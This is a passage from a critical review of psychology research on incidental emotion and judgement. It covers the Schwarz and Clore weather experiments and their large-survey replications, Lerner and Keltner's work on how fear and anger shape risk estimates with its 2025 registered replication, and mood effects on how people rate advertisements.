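The discounting result is hard to explain by mood-congruent recall. All the sad students had just described a sad memory at length, whatever they had heard about the room, so the memory was equally fresh in all three groups. If such memories lowered their answers, all three groups should have given low ones. Schwarz and Clore chose this way of inducing the mood to give the recall explanation its best chance. They concluded that the sad content made little difference once people had attributed the accompanying feeling to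 the room.

Västfjäll and colleagues cite evidence against the possibility that the story about the room made students less sad, rather than changing what they concluded from their sadness. In other research, people who knew the source of their mood relied on it less in their judgements but showed the same activity in their facial muscles. Students in the control group presumably had sad events in their past too, and writing about one changed how a student felt that afternoon without changing how her life had gone. This counts against the objection that the students' sadness was relevant to the question because it came from their own lives.

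### Telephone calls in sun and rain

Schwarz and Clore thought the procedure in the room was somewhat artificial, and they wanted a more natural version. They drew phone numbers from the student directory at the University of Illinois and assigned each to sunny or rainy weather. They made the sunny calls on the first two sunny spring days after a long grey spell, when students were out playing Frisbee for the first time in months. They made the rainy calls several days into a new spell of low cloud and rain.

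The interviewer pretended to be calling from out of town and asked 84 students a few questions about how satisfied they were with life. She went straight to these questions with some students, but first asked others, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" Schwarz and Clore were not sure this question would be enough, so the interviewer told a third group that the study was about how weather affects people's moods.

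When the interviewer did not mention the weather, students rated their lives at 6.57 out of 10 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy ones, according to figures quoted in *Subjective Well-Being* (Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden, 2012). The gap disappeared when the interviewer mentioned the weather, with students called on rainy days giving higher ratings. Sunny-day ratings did not change in the same way.

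All the calls took place on just four days, so the rainy days may have differed from the others in more than the weather. They came later in the spring, for instance, and so perhaps closer to examinations. More calls on the same days would not have solved this problem. But asking about the weather raised the rainy-day ratings, and there is no obvious reason why it should have done so if worry about examinations had lowered them.

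A gap of 1.71 points is very large. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts the standard deviation at about 1.69, which makes Cohen's d about 1. The estimate is also imprecise. If the six groups had 14 students each, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.0 points. Two groups of that size have to differ by about 1.3 points to reach statistical significance, so if the true effect was modest, any significant estimate would have exaggerated it.

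### Why only bad moods responded

In both experiments, attribution changed the answers only of people in bad moods. By the subtraction above, happy students who thought the room made people elated should have been less satisfied than happy students who had heard nothing about it. Their average was higher, at 9.7 against 8.6, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Schwarz and Clore's first explanation was that people feel mildly good most of the time, so a bad mood is unusual and needs explaining. A sad person looks for a cause and finds the room or the rain, while a happy person doesn't wonder why she is happy. If so, the search should leave a sad person with less attention for other tasks. Bless, Bohner, Schwarz and Strack tested this in 1990 by giving happy and sad people strong or weak arguments to read. The sad readers thought the arguments through and the happy ones did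 not, although the researchers had expected the sad readers to think less carefully.

Schwarz and Bless therefore revised the explanation to say that a bad mood signals that something in the situation is wrong, so people attend to details and think analytically, while a good mood signals that all is well, so people fall back on what they already believe. In this view, sad students were more likely to work out where their mood came from because they were thinking more carefully in general. This fits the 1990 result better, but that experiment was about persuasion and did not test whether careful thought makes people discount a mood.

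Both explanations would be unnecessary if the good moods had not raised satisfaction in the first place. Students who recalled a happy event and heard nothing about the room averaged 8.6, slightly below the control group's 8.9, so there was no effect for attribution to remove. Simonsohn similarly reads the telephone results as showing that students were no happier on the first sunny days of spring but were unhappier on the rainy ones. If people are usually in a mildly good mood, as Schwarz says, sunshine or a happy memory may add very little to it. The two experiments therefore can't show whether attribution would remove the effect of a good mood that did change people's answers.

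### A pleasant room and a modest dormitory

In *Soccer, rooms, and the quality of your life* (1987), Schwarz, Strack, Kommer and Wagner went on to ask which judgements a mood affects. They proposed that evaluating a whole life is so complicated that people simplify the task by consulting their mood. People can more easily answer a narrower question, such as how good their housing is, from relevant facts and comparisons.

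They tested this by questioning students in either a very pleasant or a very unpleasant room. Students in the pleasant room were more satisfied with their lives but less satisfied with their own housing. In Schwarz's explanation, the room changed the students' mood, which affected their answers about life. It also gave them something to compare their own housing with, and even a modest dormitory seems luxurious after a very unpleasant room.

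The reversal rules out the simple explanation that a pleasant room just made people give higher numbers, because they would then have given higher numbers for housing too. It is also some evidence against mood-congruent recall, because a bad mood should have reminded students of what was wrong with their dormitories. But the comparison with the room may have outweighed a smaller effect of recall, so the housing answers are much better evidence for contrast than against recall.

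In other experiments from the same period, even trivial pleasures reportedly changed how people evaluated their lives. Feddersen and colleagues mention a dime left on a photocopier and a chocolate bar, and Västfjäll and colleagues mention news that one's favourite soccer team had won. If such things regularly shift people's answers, they are a problem for the several governments that use life satisfaction to measure social progress. Schwarz and Strack made this argument in a 1999 chapter on reports of well-being. On the blog Replication Index, *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack’s (1999) “Reports of Subjective Well-Being”* calls the chapter's evidence weak and biased, and laments the chapter's strong influence on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

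### A million people and the weather

Survey researchers can look for the effect of weather without setting up an experiment. They know when and where each interview took place, so they can look up whether the sun was shining.

Feddersen and colleagues did this with nine years of an Australian household survey and records from about 850 weather stations. The survey asks people every year how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the full data contain about 90,000 answers. Because the same people take part repeatedly, the researchers could compare each person's answers over time. Otherwise temperament could distort the result. For example, an active, contented person may be out when the sun shines and available for an interview only when it rains.

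The subtitle of their paper says that weather matters, but Simonsohn counts the same Australian research as a failure to replicate, with an effect of basically zero. Both descriptions are defensible. On a day with one standard deviation more sunlight than average, people rated their lives 0.012 points higher. This effect was statistically significant, but it is less than a hundredth of the gap that Schwarz and Clore reported. Rainfall had no significant effect when each person's ratings were compared only with their own ratings at other times.

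Feddersen and colleagues compare the effects of ordinary changes in the weather with the effect of doubling a household's income. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because income mattered so little in their data. A ten per cent rise in income went with an increase of 0.0024 points in life satisfaction. The pattern is also odd for an effect that supposedly works through mood. People were slightly less satisfied when air pressure was high, although high pressure usually brings fine weather.

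One result from Feddersen and colleagues fits the 1987 hypothesis. Weather had almost no significant effect on nine narrower judgements, including satisfaction with one's job, home and health. They conclude that weather sways people more easily when a question is hard to answer. But the effect on overall satisfaction was already tiny, so the effects on the narrower judgements may only have been slightly smaller or harder to detect.

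Lucas and Lawless analysed an even larger sample, of about a million Americans, and found no meaningful effect of weather on life satisfaction. The effect was no larger on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season, or on days when the sunshine differed from that of the days before. These checks matter because Schwarz and Clore had not picked average days, and the first warm afternoon after a grey winter may well improve people's mood more than yet another sunny day in summer.

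Some large surveys do find an effect. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad's *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction* reports a statistically significant effect in two Canadian health surveys, which was stronger among women and people in poor health. Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier?*, describes a Chinese study by Liu, Zhang and Zhao that followed nearly 30,000 people between 2010 and 2018. The researchers reported slightly higher satisfaction on sunnier days, especially among people who worked outdoors. Sunshine after the interview did not predict people's answers, so the association probably didn't come from a slower trend that accompanied good weather. The Chinese result is evidence against an effect of exactly zero everywhere, but it doesn't support a gap of 1.71 points.

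Despite this, the original finding is still presented as established fact. *How weather conditions affect well-being*, a review published in July 2025, cites Schwarz and Clore as showing that people report more happiness on sunny days than on rainy ones.

### Is a gap of 1.7 points believable?

Simonsohn argues that the original gap would be implausible even if nobody had tried to replicate it. The table below compares it with other differences in life satisfaction, all on scales that run to 10. The comparison between married and widowed people is from Simonsohn, and the other figures are from Feddersen and colleagues.

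| Comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Sunny and rainy days in the 1983 experiment | 1.71 |
| People who married and people who lost a spouse in the past year | about 1.5 |
| Before and after acquiring a severe disability | 0.46 |
| Most and least favourable weather in the Australian data | 0.32 |
| Employed and unemployed | 0.20 |
| Average sunlight and one standard deviation more | 0.012 |

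The comparison with widowhood is striking but not decisive. Schwarz and Clore proposed that a passing mood can count for more than a person's circumstances when she judges her life as a whole, so they could accept that rain had the larger effect on a given afternoon.

The gap is harder to reconcile with how consistently people answer the question. Suppose half the Australian interviews had fallen on rainy days and half on sunny ones, with a gap of 1.71 points between them. Given the spread of answers in that survey, weather would have accounted for nearly a third of the variation. But lasting differences between people account for about 60% of it. Weather would therefore have to explain most of the rest, leaving little for illness, divorce, unemployment and other changes in a person's life. Few days are as dismal as the ones Schwarz and Clore chose, but even a much weaker effect on ordinary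 wet days would have been obvious in 90,000 answers.

Simonsohn considers several differences in method that might have made the surveys miss the effect. Schwarz and Clore chose days on which the weather should have had a strong effect, whereas the surveys covered the whole range of days. But the low ratings in 1983 came from the rainy days, which were several days into a wet spell and so, like most days, resembled the days before them. Respondents in a long survey might also have attributed their mood to an earlier question before they reached the one about life. But the students were hours into their day when the telephone rang, and had presumably judged plenty of other things by then. The Australians' answers were also no noisier than the students'. Their standard deviation was a little lower, at 1.52, and comparing each person with herself removed much of the remaining noise.

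Of these possibilities, the effect of earlier questions is the hardest to dismiss. Simonsohn acknowledges that a mood might start to influence judgements again after a few hours but not within a few minutes. If so, a long interview would weaken the effect more than a morning of ordinary life would. Nobody has shown that moods work this way, and it would be a convenient coincidence if they did.

### Does rain change people's moods?

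Schwarz gave a different answer in an email that Simonsohn describes. He said that the 1983 experiment was about the misattribution of mood, not about weather or life satisfaction, and that the surveys that supposedly failed to replicate it did not measure mood.

He has a point, because the telephone experiment involves three claims: that weather changes people's moods, that their moods change how satisfied they say they are with their lives, and that people who attribute the mood to the weather stop relying on it. The surveys tested only whether weather changes reported satisfaction. If it doesn't, the reason may be that mood has no influence on the answers or that the weather never changed anybody's mood. The second would not count against the feelings-as-information theory, and Simonsohn agrees that his criticism does not show the theory to be wrong.

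The evidence that weather changes mood is thin. In *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, Yarkoni (2015) reviews several studies and finds that large effects appear only in those with very small samples. Denissen and colleagues followed 1,233 Germans and found that weather accounted for very little of the day-to-day variation in their moods. Coviello and colleagues analysed the posts of 10 million Facebook users in 100 American cities and found that on rainy days, positive posts fell by about 1% and negative posts rose by about 1%. Yarkoni once spent nearly two weeks looking for an effect of weather on the moods that thousands of bloggers had attached to their entries. He found none, although the bloggers said they felt cold more often when the temperature was lower.

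If weather affects satisfaction only through mood, its effect on satisfaction should be even smaller than its effect on mood. Suppose that rain lowers mood by a tenth of a standard deviation, and that each standard deviation of mood shifts reported satisfaction by half a standard deviation. Rain would then lower reported satisfaction by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point on the scale that the students used. A researcher would need more than 6,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting this effect. At the same rate, rain would have to lower mood by about two standard deviations to lower satisfaction by 1.71 points, which would be an extraordinary effect for a few days of drizzle.

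So Schwarz's reply defends the theory but weakens the experiment. If weather barely changes mood, it was a poor way to put students in a bad mood, and it is hard to see how it could have lowered their satisfaction with life so much. The students did report better moods on sunny days. But the interviewer asked about mood after asking about life satisfaction, and a student who had just said her life was going badly may then have reported a worse mood.

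Schwarz is also somewhat inconsistent in demanding that other researchers measure mood. He cites a study of 26 countries by Hirshleifer and Shumway, in which share prices were more likely to rise when the sun shone on the city with the main stock exchange, and attributes this to investors' good moods. Here he infers mood from the weather, as one might when interpreting the surveys.

Yarkoni suggests how weather could matter more than the averages imply. Rain may depress some people, cheer others and leave most indifferent, so that the effects cancel out across a large sample. Mood could still bias each person's judgement. People also tend to move to places whose weather they like and get used to the weather they have, which would make the effects of ordinary variation hard to see. None of this helps explain the 1983 result, though, since that was itself an average over groups of students.

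### Experiments that induced the mood

The direct way to test whether mood changes reported life satisfaction is to induce a mood rather than rely on the weather. *The effect of mood on judgments of subjective well-being* (Yap, Wortman and colleagues, 2016) reports nine direct and conceptual replications of earlier studies, each with between 118 and 401 participants. In most of them, mood had no statistically significant effect on judgements of life satisfaction or happiness. Where the effect was significant, it was substantially smaller than in the earlier research.

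Schwarz's reply to the weather surveys doesn't apply to these experiments. They were designed to test the effect of mood itself, so it doesn't matter that weather affects mood only weakly. A defender of the original findings could still argue that an induction changed people's mood too little or not at all, but would have to show this from each experiment's manipulation check. Saying that moods are hard to induce in general would not be enough, because the original experiments faced the same difficulty with far fewer people.

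Yap and colleagues' nine experiments gave mostly non-significant results, which is roughly what one would expect if mood has a small effect on reported life satisfaction. Assuming that each experiment compared two groups of equal size, about eight of the nine should have been significant if the true effect were medium-sized (a d of 0.5), about three if d were 0.2, and most likely none or one if there were no effect. The results are also compatible with an effect closer to zero, though they do not prove that mood has no effect. They are hard to reconcile with a medium-sized effect, and even harder to reconcile with the d of about 1 from the telephone experiment.

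A small effect is less worrying for people who use these surveys. Moods vary between respondents, and most of that variation averages out in a large sample. Feddersen and colleagues cite research in which people answered the same question about their well-being twice in one day, and the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. Passing influences, possibly including mood, could explain some of the difference between the answers, but people clearly don't form an entirely new judgement of their lives each time they are asked.

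### Can attribution remove an effect this small?

The claim that attribution removes the effect of mood is the most important of the three for the theory, because it separates feelings-as-information from mood-congruent recall. It is also the hardest to test, because it requires comparing the gap between two groups with the gap between two others. That takes about four times as many people in total as comparing two groups to see whether mood matters. If d is 0.2, it takes about 3,200 people instead of about 800. Schwarz and Clore had 61 people in one experiment and 84 in the other.

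Schwarz lists later experiments in which attribution removed the effect of a mood on other judgements, such as the evaluation of products. For satisfaction with life, the case still depends heavily on the two experiments of 1983. In the telephone experiment, both the effect of the weather and its removal depend on the 14 or so students who were called on a rainy day and heard nothing about the weather. Their average was lower than the other groups' averages. If those students happened to be less satisfied with their lives than the rest, rain would seem to have lowered their ratings, and the remark about the weather would seem to have removed that effect, even if neither had made any difference.

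## Fear, anger and estimates of risk

The theories described so far sort feelings by valence, or how pleasant they are. If only valence mattered, fear and anger should both make people overestimate risks, as sad news seemed to do to Johnson and Tversky's readers. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner doubted this, remarking in *Beyond valence* (2000) that one would expect a very fearful leader to make different decisions from an angry one. They predicted that fear raises people's estimates of risk and anger lowers them. A theory based on valence also predicts that fear raises estimates, so the disagreement is about anger.

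### Certainty and control

Lerner and Keltner's appraisal-tendency framework is based on the idea that an emotion includes an appraisal, or view, of the situation that caused it. In 1985 Smith and Ellsworth asked people to recall emotional experiences and rate the events on six dimensions, including pleasantness, certainty, control and responsibility. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but a frightened person doesn't know what will happen and feels that circumstances control the outcome. An angry person feels sure about what happened, blames somebody else for it, and thinks that people control the outcome.

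According to this theory, appraisals carry over to matters unrelated to the original event. Keltner, Ellsworth and Edwards had already found some evidence for this in 1993, when angry people in their research tended to blame other people for later events, while sad people tended to blame circumstances. Estimates of risk were an obvious next test, because earlier research had found that hazards seem riskier when people feel uncertain about them or unable to control them.

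The framework is compatible with both of the older theories. People might treat their sense of certainty and control as information, much as they are thought to treat a bad mood, or fearful and angry people might remember different things. Lerner and Keltner acknowledged that their first study could not distinguish between these possibilities.

They did not expect the same effect for every event. If something is plainly within a person's control, or plainly outside it, she can see that in any mood. Suppose a woman thinks that her chance of a heart attack in the next ten years is 10% if it depends on how she lives and 30% if it depends on luck and her genes. If p is how confident she is that it depends on how she lives, her estimate is

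10p + 30(1 − p)

With p at 0.5 she says 20%. If anger raises p to 0.7 she says 16%, and if fear lowers it to 0.3 she says 24%. These numbers are invented, but they show why ambiguity matters. If the question is about something she clearly can't control, p stays near 0 whatever she feels, and neither emotion can change her estimate by this route. Valence may then be all that is left, in which case fear and anger should both make her pessimistic. (Ambiguity here means that it is unclear how certain or controllable an event is. An event can be ambiguous in this sense and still have a clearly unpleasant affective tone, as a heart attack does.)

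### From usual emotions to induced ones

In Lerner and Keltner's first test, 97 students answered questions about how fearful and how angry they usually are. They then used Johnson and Tversky's questionnaire to estimate yearly deaths from 12 causes. More fearful students gave higher estimates and angrier students gave lower ones.

Both results were statistically significant, but only after Lerner and Keltner adjusted for the overlap between fear and anger. Fearful people also tend to be angry (the correlation was 0.48), so they put both emotions into one regression, which measures how each relates to the estimates when the other is held constant. Their figures imply that without the adjustment, anger had a correlation of only about −0.10 with the estimates, and fear about 0.16. With 97 people, neither would have been significant. The adjustment makes sense for isolating what anger contributes,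 but without it, the angry students did not clearly give lower estimates than anyone else.

Lerner and Keltner (2001) reported four more studies in *Fear, anger, and risk*. The first three measured the emotions that people usually feel, and only the fourth induced emotions.

The first study gave 75 students a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second version describes the same options in terms of deaths, which usually makes people more willing to gamble (the framing effect). In both versions, fearful students leaned towards the certain option and angry students towards the gamble. Because the problem gives the odds, the study measured students' willingness to take risks, not how large they thought the risks were.

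In the second study, which is more relevant to the question, 601 students compared their own chances of experiencing 26 future events, some good and some bad, with other people's. Fearful students were relatively pessimistic and angry students relatively optimistic, about both good and bad events. In this respect, angry people were more like happy people than fearful ones, which is hard to explain by valence alone.

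For the third study, Lerner and Keltner selected 118 people who scored well above average on fear, anger or happiness but not on the other two. They had asked a separate group to rate how certain and controllable each event was. Fearful and angry people's estimates differed much less for clear-cut events than for ambiguous ones, as the framework predicts. An experimenter asked the questions face to face, in case happy and angry people were claiming to be safe from misfortune only because nobody was watching, but their optimism was just as strong.

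In the fourth study, Lerner and Keltner induced fear or anger instead of measuring it, and again the angry participants were more optimistic. Of the four studies, only this one can show that the emotions caused the difference. Lerner and Keltner also reported that participants' sense of control statistically accounted for the effect. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not manipulate the sense of control. Participants who felt optimistic for some other reason may have concluded that things were under control.

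### Sad events and angering events

DeSteno, Petty and colleagues (2000), in *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood*, also argued that valence is too crude, but made a different prediction. In four studies, they found evidence that an emotion raises estimates of events that match it, so sad people give higher estimates for sad events and angry people for events that would make them angry. If people were asked how many people will lose a parent this year and how many will be cheated by a builder, sadness should mainly raise the first answer and anger the second.

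This does not fit easily with the claim that anger lowers estimates of risk. Lerner and Keltner could reply that angry people readily blame others, so they should expect more cheating, and that control matters more when the question is about heart attacks. That is plausible, but a framework with six dimensions can explain many results after the fact. A study tests the framework only when researchers say in advance which dimension should matter, as Lerner and Keltner did for risk.

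DeSteno and colleagues thought people were using their emotions as information. Bower's network could produce the same pattern if anger and sadness each activate memories of events that evoke that emotion.

### A national experiment after 11 September

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner and colleagues (2003) tested these ideas on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, rather than on students, in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*, the researchers first questioned people nine days after the attacks, through internet-connected televisions in their homes. Eight weeks later, they randomly assigned people to see news material chosen to make them either afraid or angry.

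Participants then judged how likely various events were in the next 12 months. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003), which uses the same sample, lists five terror-related events, such as being injured in an attack, and three routine risks, such as being the victim of some other violent crime. People who had seen the frightening material gave higher estimates than those who had seen the infuriating material. The pattern was the same for the emotions that people already felt. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60% to 80% of that gap.

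For the terrorism questions, however, the affect was not incidental, because the material concerned the attacks and the fear it caused was about terrorism. A frightening report may also contain more information about danger than an infuriating one. The routine risks provide a better test, because a news report about terrorism gives people little information about their chance of catching flu. According to *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, angry participants gave lower estimates for these too. Participants did distinguish between the two kinds of risk, since Fischhoff and colleagues found that whether people lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center was related to their estimates of terror risks but not of routine ones.

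Without a neutral group, the comparison also can't show whether fear raised the estimates, anger lowered them, or both.

The estimates were far too high whatever emotion people felt. On average, people gave themselves a 20% chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the following year and gave the average American a 48% chance, according to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003). The angry participants' lower estimates were therefore probably more accurate, although their anger was no better evidence of the risk than the others' fear.

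The researchers returned to the sample in late 2002. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005), in *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*, report that inducing fear again led to higher risk estimates than inducing anger. This time the difference also appeared when people judged how large the risks had been over the past year.

### The registered replication

By March 2022, Google Scholar listed nearly 5,000 citations of Lerner and Keltner's 2001 paper, but there seemed to be no published direct replication. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) reran the first three of the original studies. They had noticed that some of the original p-values were 0.055 and 0.08, even though Lerner and Keltner had used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. The replication was a registered report, meaning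 that referees approved the plan before anyone collected the data, so the researchers could not choose their hypotheses to suit the results.

Lu and colleagues combined the three studies into one online survey of 780 Americans. Participants completed scales measuring their usual fear, anger and happiness, and compared their own chances of experiencing 23 events with those of other people of their age and gender. They also answered the disease problem, which now described a pandemic that threatened 600,000 people.

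The table shows the results in standard deviations, calculated from Lu and colleagues' figures. Positive numbers mean more optimism or, in the last row, more willingness to gamble. The first column of numbers shows the plain correlation with anger. Each of the other columns shows the difference associated with scoring one standard deviation higher on one emotion, among people who score the same on the other two.

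| Judgement | Anger, unadjusted | Anger, adjusted | Fear, adjusted | Happiness, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All events | −0.15 | 0.13 | −0.20 | 0.39 |
| Good events | 0.06 | 0.27 | −0.12 | 0.31 |
| Bad events | −0.28 | −0.09 | −0.16 | 0.24 |
| Ambiguous events | −0.05 | 0.23 | −0.25 | 0.31 |
| Clear-cut events | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.14 | 0.38 |
| Disease problem | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.11 |

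From the adjusted figures, Lu and colleagues concluded that the framework held for all events combined, for good events and for ambiguous events. It did not hold for bad events, where anger, like fear, was associated with pessimism. It held only partly for the disease problem, where angry people were more willing to gamble, as predicted, but fear made no detectable difference. For clear-cut events, anger was not significantly related to optimism. Chambers (2024), who handled the review, accepted the manuscript under a heading that begins *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*.

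Calling the evidence on anger mixed may be generous. Before adjusting for other emotions, angrier people were more pessimistic. They look more optimistic only when compared with people who are equally fearful and equally happy but less angry. That comparison is legitimate and may isolate something real about anger, but it doesn't justify saying that angry people underestimate their risks.

After adjustment, angrier people rated both good and bad events as more likely to happen to them. Averaging the two gives a score that looks like mild optimism, but it could just as well come from a habit of giving high answers, the same problem that arose when Johnson and Tversky asked only about misfortunes. Some of the pessimism about bad events may also have been accurate, since Lerner and Keltner cited research in 2000 showing that anger-prone people tend to lead riskier lives. Neither explanation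 works for the original study of 601 students, in which angry people were also optimistic about bad events, but that result did not replicate.

This also affects the finding about ambiguity. Lu and colleagues asked their own participants how certain and controllable the events were, and only four of the seven events that Lerner and Keltner had classed as ambiguous remained so. Under the new classification, anger was again associated with optimism for ambiguous events but not for clear-cut ones. But six of the seven events now classed as ambiguous were good ones, such as winning an award, compared with five of the 16 clear-cut events. If anger's effect depended only on whether an event was good or bad, each extra point on the anger scale would raise optimism by 0.55 points for the ambiguous events and 0.08 for the clear-cut ones. The actual figures were 0.63 and 0.04, so the new classification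 adds almost no support for the role of ambiguity. Under Lerner and Keltner's original classification, the mix of good and bad events explains only about 30% of the difference in anger's effect between ambiguous and clear-cut events, so ambiguity could matter more there.

Lu and colleagues also tested hope, and found that hopeful people were more optimistic about ambiguous events. Smith and Ellsworth had described hope as pleasant but low in certainty and control, so if those appraisals drive people's estimates, hopeful people should have been pessimistic, as fearful people are. This failed prediction is perhaps not very damaging, because the questionnaire measures hope as confidence that one can find ways to reach one's goals, and someone who scores high on that presumably feels much control. A scale that measured hope for something beyond one's control, such as a good result from a medical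 test, would have been fairer.

### What a replicated correlation shows

With 780 people in the replication, the associations it found are unlikely to be flukes. Their cause is as unclear as it was in 2001, because a third factor could produce the same associations in a larger sample too. A weak heart, for example, may make somebody anxious most of the time and also give her good reason to expect a heart attack. Repeating the survey with more people would not show whether her anxiety had also affected her estimate.

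These studies are also hard to use as evidence about incidental affect, because how fearful a person usually is depends partly on the life she leads, and the questions were about her own future. Someone who has just read a sad newspaper story and has to guess how many people die in floods is in a quite different position. Lerner and Keltner assumed that lasting and momentary emotions affect judgement in similar ways. In their study of 97 students, usual fear predicted how afraid people felt at the time, but the link for anger was weaker and not significant (p = 0.09).

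The replication could still have weakened the framework, because it would have been hard to keep believing that fear and anger work in opposite ways if both had shown the same relationship with every estimate. But evidence that they cause the difference has to come from experiments that induce those emotions. Lu and colleagues left out Lerner and Keltner's fourth study, which they thought better suited to a later, carefully controlled laboratory test.

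### Emotions and risky choices

More experiments have been done on choices than on estimates. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers, 2022) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 28 of them. Anger made people more willing to choose risky or uncertain options. There was no evidence that fear, sadness or positive emotions had any effect.

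The replication's results for the disease problem match these for anger and fear, but not for happiness, which went with slightly more willingness to gamble. Lu and colleagues found no framing effect, which is part of why they suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic may have changed how people respond to such a problem. But their averages show a framing effect. On a six-point scale, people's average preference for the gamble was 3.61 when the options described deaths and 2.80 when they described lives saved. The effect seems to be absent from their regression because it was estimated for someone who scored zero on every emotion, and the scales start at one. The problem worked much as it usually does, so the pandemic doesn't convincingly explain the missing effect of fear.

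Individual experiments have produced conflicting results. *Fear, anger, and risk* reported opposite effects of fear and anger however the problem was framed, whereas *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking in the gain frame* (2015) reported them, according to its title, in choices about gains. *Fear, Anger, and Risk Preference Reversals* (She, Eimontaite and colleagues, 2017) calls the earlier results on risky choice contradictory. The meta-analysis tested whether the differences between experiments were explained by framing, by whether real money was at stake, or by whether other people were present, and none of these made a significant difference. Bartholomeyczik and colleagues point out that small samples may be the reason. The meta-analysis could also have missed a modest effect of fear, because its 28 experiments were spread over several emotions.

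The result for anger is the best causal evidence that a feeling's effects depend on more than its valence. It does not show that anger makes dangers seem smaller, because an angry person who takes a gamble at known odds may just care less about losing.

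## Advertisements, photographs and peanut butter: when the object has a clear emotional tone

A photograph of a crying child upsets most people, whatever their mood beforehand. An object's affective tone is the feeling it tends to evoke. If Västfjäll and colleagues are right that strong integral feelings reduce the influence of incidental ones, a mood should shift judgements of things with an ambiguous tone more than judgements of clearly pleasant or unpleasant things. Several experiments suggest this, but the evidence is weaker than confident summaries of it imply.

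### Slides and peanut butter

In a 1982 study, Isen and Shalker showed people slides of pleasant, unpleasant and neutral local scenes and asked how pleasant each one was. A good mood affected ratings of the neutral slides more than ratings of the others. Ten years later, Miniard, Bhatla and Sirdeshmukh used music to put people in a pleasant or unpleasant mood and asked them to rate a brand of peanut butter. Mood affected the ratings more when the taste was ambiguous than when it was plainly good or bad.

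The rating scale could produce some of this. If someone would already give a lovely view the top mark or a foul taste the bottom mark, a matching mood can't push the rating any further. But the scale leaves plenty of room for a good mood to raise the rating of an ugly slide, and Isen and Shalker found a weaker effect there too.

### Mozart and an insurance company

In *When Arousal Influences Ad Evaluation and Valence Does Not (and Vice Versa)*, Gorn, Pham and Sin (2001) tested the same idea with advertisements. In their first experiment, 80 business students listened, one at a time, to five minutes of music, supposedly for a study of musical appreciation. Each then went to another room for what looked like a company's test of an advertisement.

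Some students heard the allegro from Mozart's *Eine kleine Nachtmusik* and others heard an Indian classical piece that earlier listeners had found unpleasant. The researchers had tested 44 pieces to find two that differed in pleasantness but not in arousal. A separate group of 20 people rated their pleasure at 7.1 out of 9 after the Mozart and 3.0 after the other piece, while their arousal ratings were similar (7.6 and 7.1).

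The advertisement was for a fictitious insurance company. One version had a photograph of two parents and a child, all smiling, and the other had a more distant shot of a man and a woman out walking. Everything else was identical. After 40 seconds, the students rated the advertisement on four seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

| Advertisement | Pleasant music | Unpleasant music | Difference |
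|---|---|---|---|
| Couple walking (ambiguous) | 3.66 | 3.16 | 0.50 |
| Happy family (positive) | 3.64 | 3.84 | −0.20 |

The students liked the ambiguous version better after pleasant music, but they didn't like the happy family any better. All four average ratings are near the middle of the scale, so a lack of room for higher ratings can't explain the difference.

Chance could easily explain the different results for the two advertisements. The half-point difference for the ambiguous advertisement has a p-value of .05 only on a one-tailed test, and about .10 on the usual two-tailed one. More importantly, the hypothesis is that mood matters more for one advertisement than for the other, and a significant effect for one alongside a non-significant effect for the other does not show that. The interaction test, which compares the two effects directly, had a p-value of .10. The reported figures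 imply a 95% confidence interval for the mood effect of about −0.1 to 1.1 points for the couple and −0.8 to 0.4 for the family. A true effect of 0.3 points for both would be compatible with all the results in the table.

A test would need about 240 students to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 0.7-point difference between the two mood effects, which is the difference found here. But 0.2 of those 0.7 points come from a slight, unpredicted reversal for the happy-family advertisement. If mood makes no difference to that advertisement, the test would need about 460 students, and one with 80 would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If the true effect on the ambiguous advertisement is a d of 0.2 rather than 0.5, the test would need more than 3,000 students.

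The two advertisements also differed less than their labels suggest. Students rated the family version 4.88 out of 7 for pleasantness and the couple version 4.30, so the experiment compared a fairly pleasant advertisement with a slightly pleasant one.

The same four numbers have another possible explanation. After unpleasant music, students rated the family 0.68 points above the couple, and after pleasant music they rated the two alike. Perhaps a bad mood made them look more carefully, as Schwarz and Bless would expect. Gorn and colleagues reject this explanation because the versions differed only in one simple photograph, which takes little scrutiny. They seem right, but their argument rests on plausibility, and the data can't show whether it is correct.

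### Lively music and an orphan

The second experiment, with 128 students, replaced the ambiguous advertisement with one that showed a distressed five-year-old orphan whose parent had died in a car accident. Its headline urged readers to protect their own children. This time the experiment used four pieces of music, so that pleasant and unpleasant music could each be lively or calm.

Ratings were about the same after pleasant music (3.49 on average) as after unpleasant music (3.58). This null result is more informative than the one in the first experiment, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.2 points, which excludes a mood-congruent effect of half a point. This is fair evidence that mood mattered little to these clearly toned advertisements. The claim that mood mattered to the ambiguous one is weaker, because the results of both experiments would not be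 very surprising if pleasant music had no effect on anyone's opinion of any of the three advertisements.

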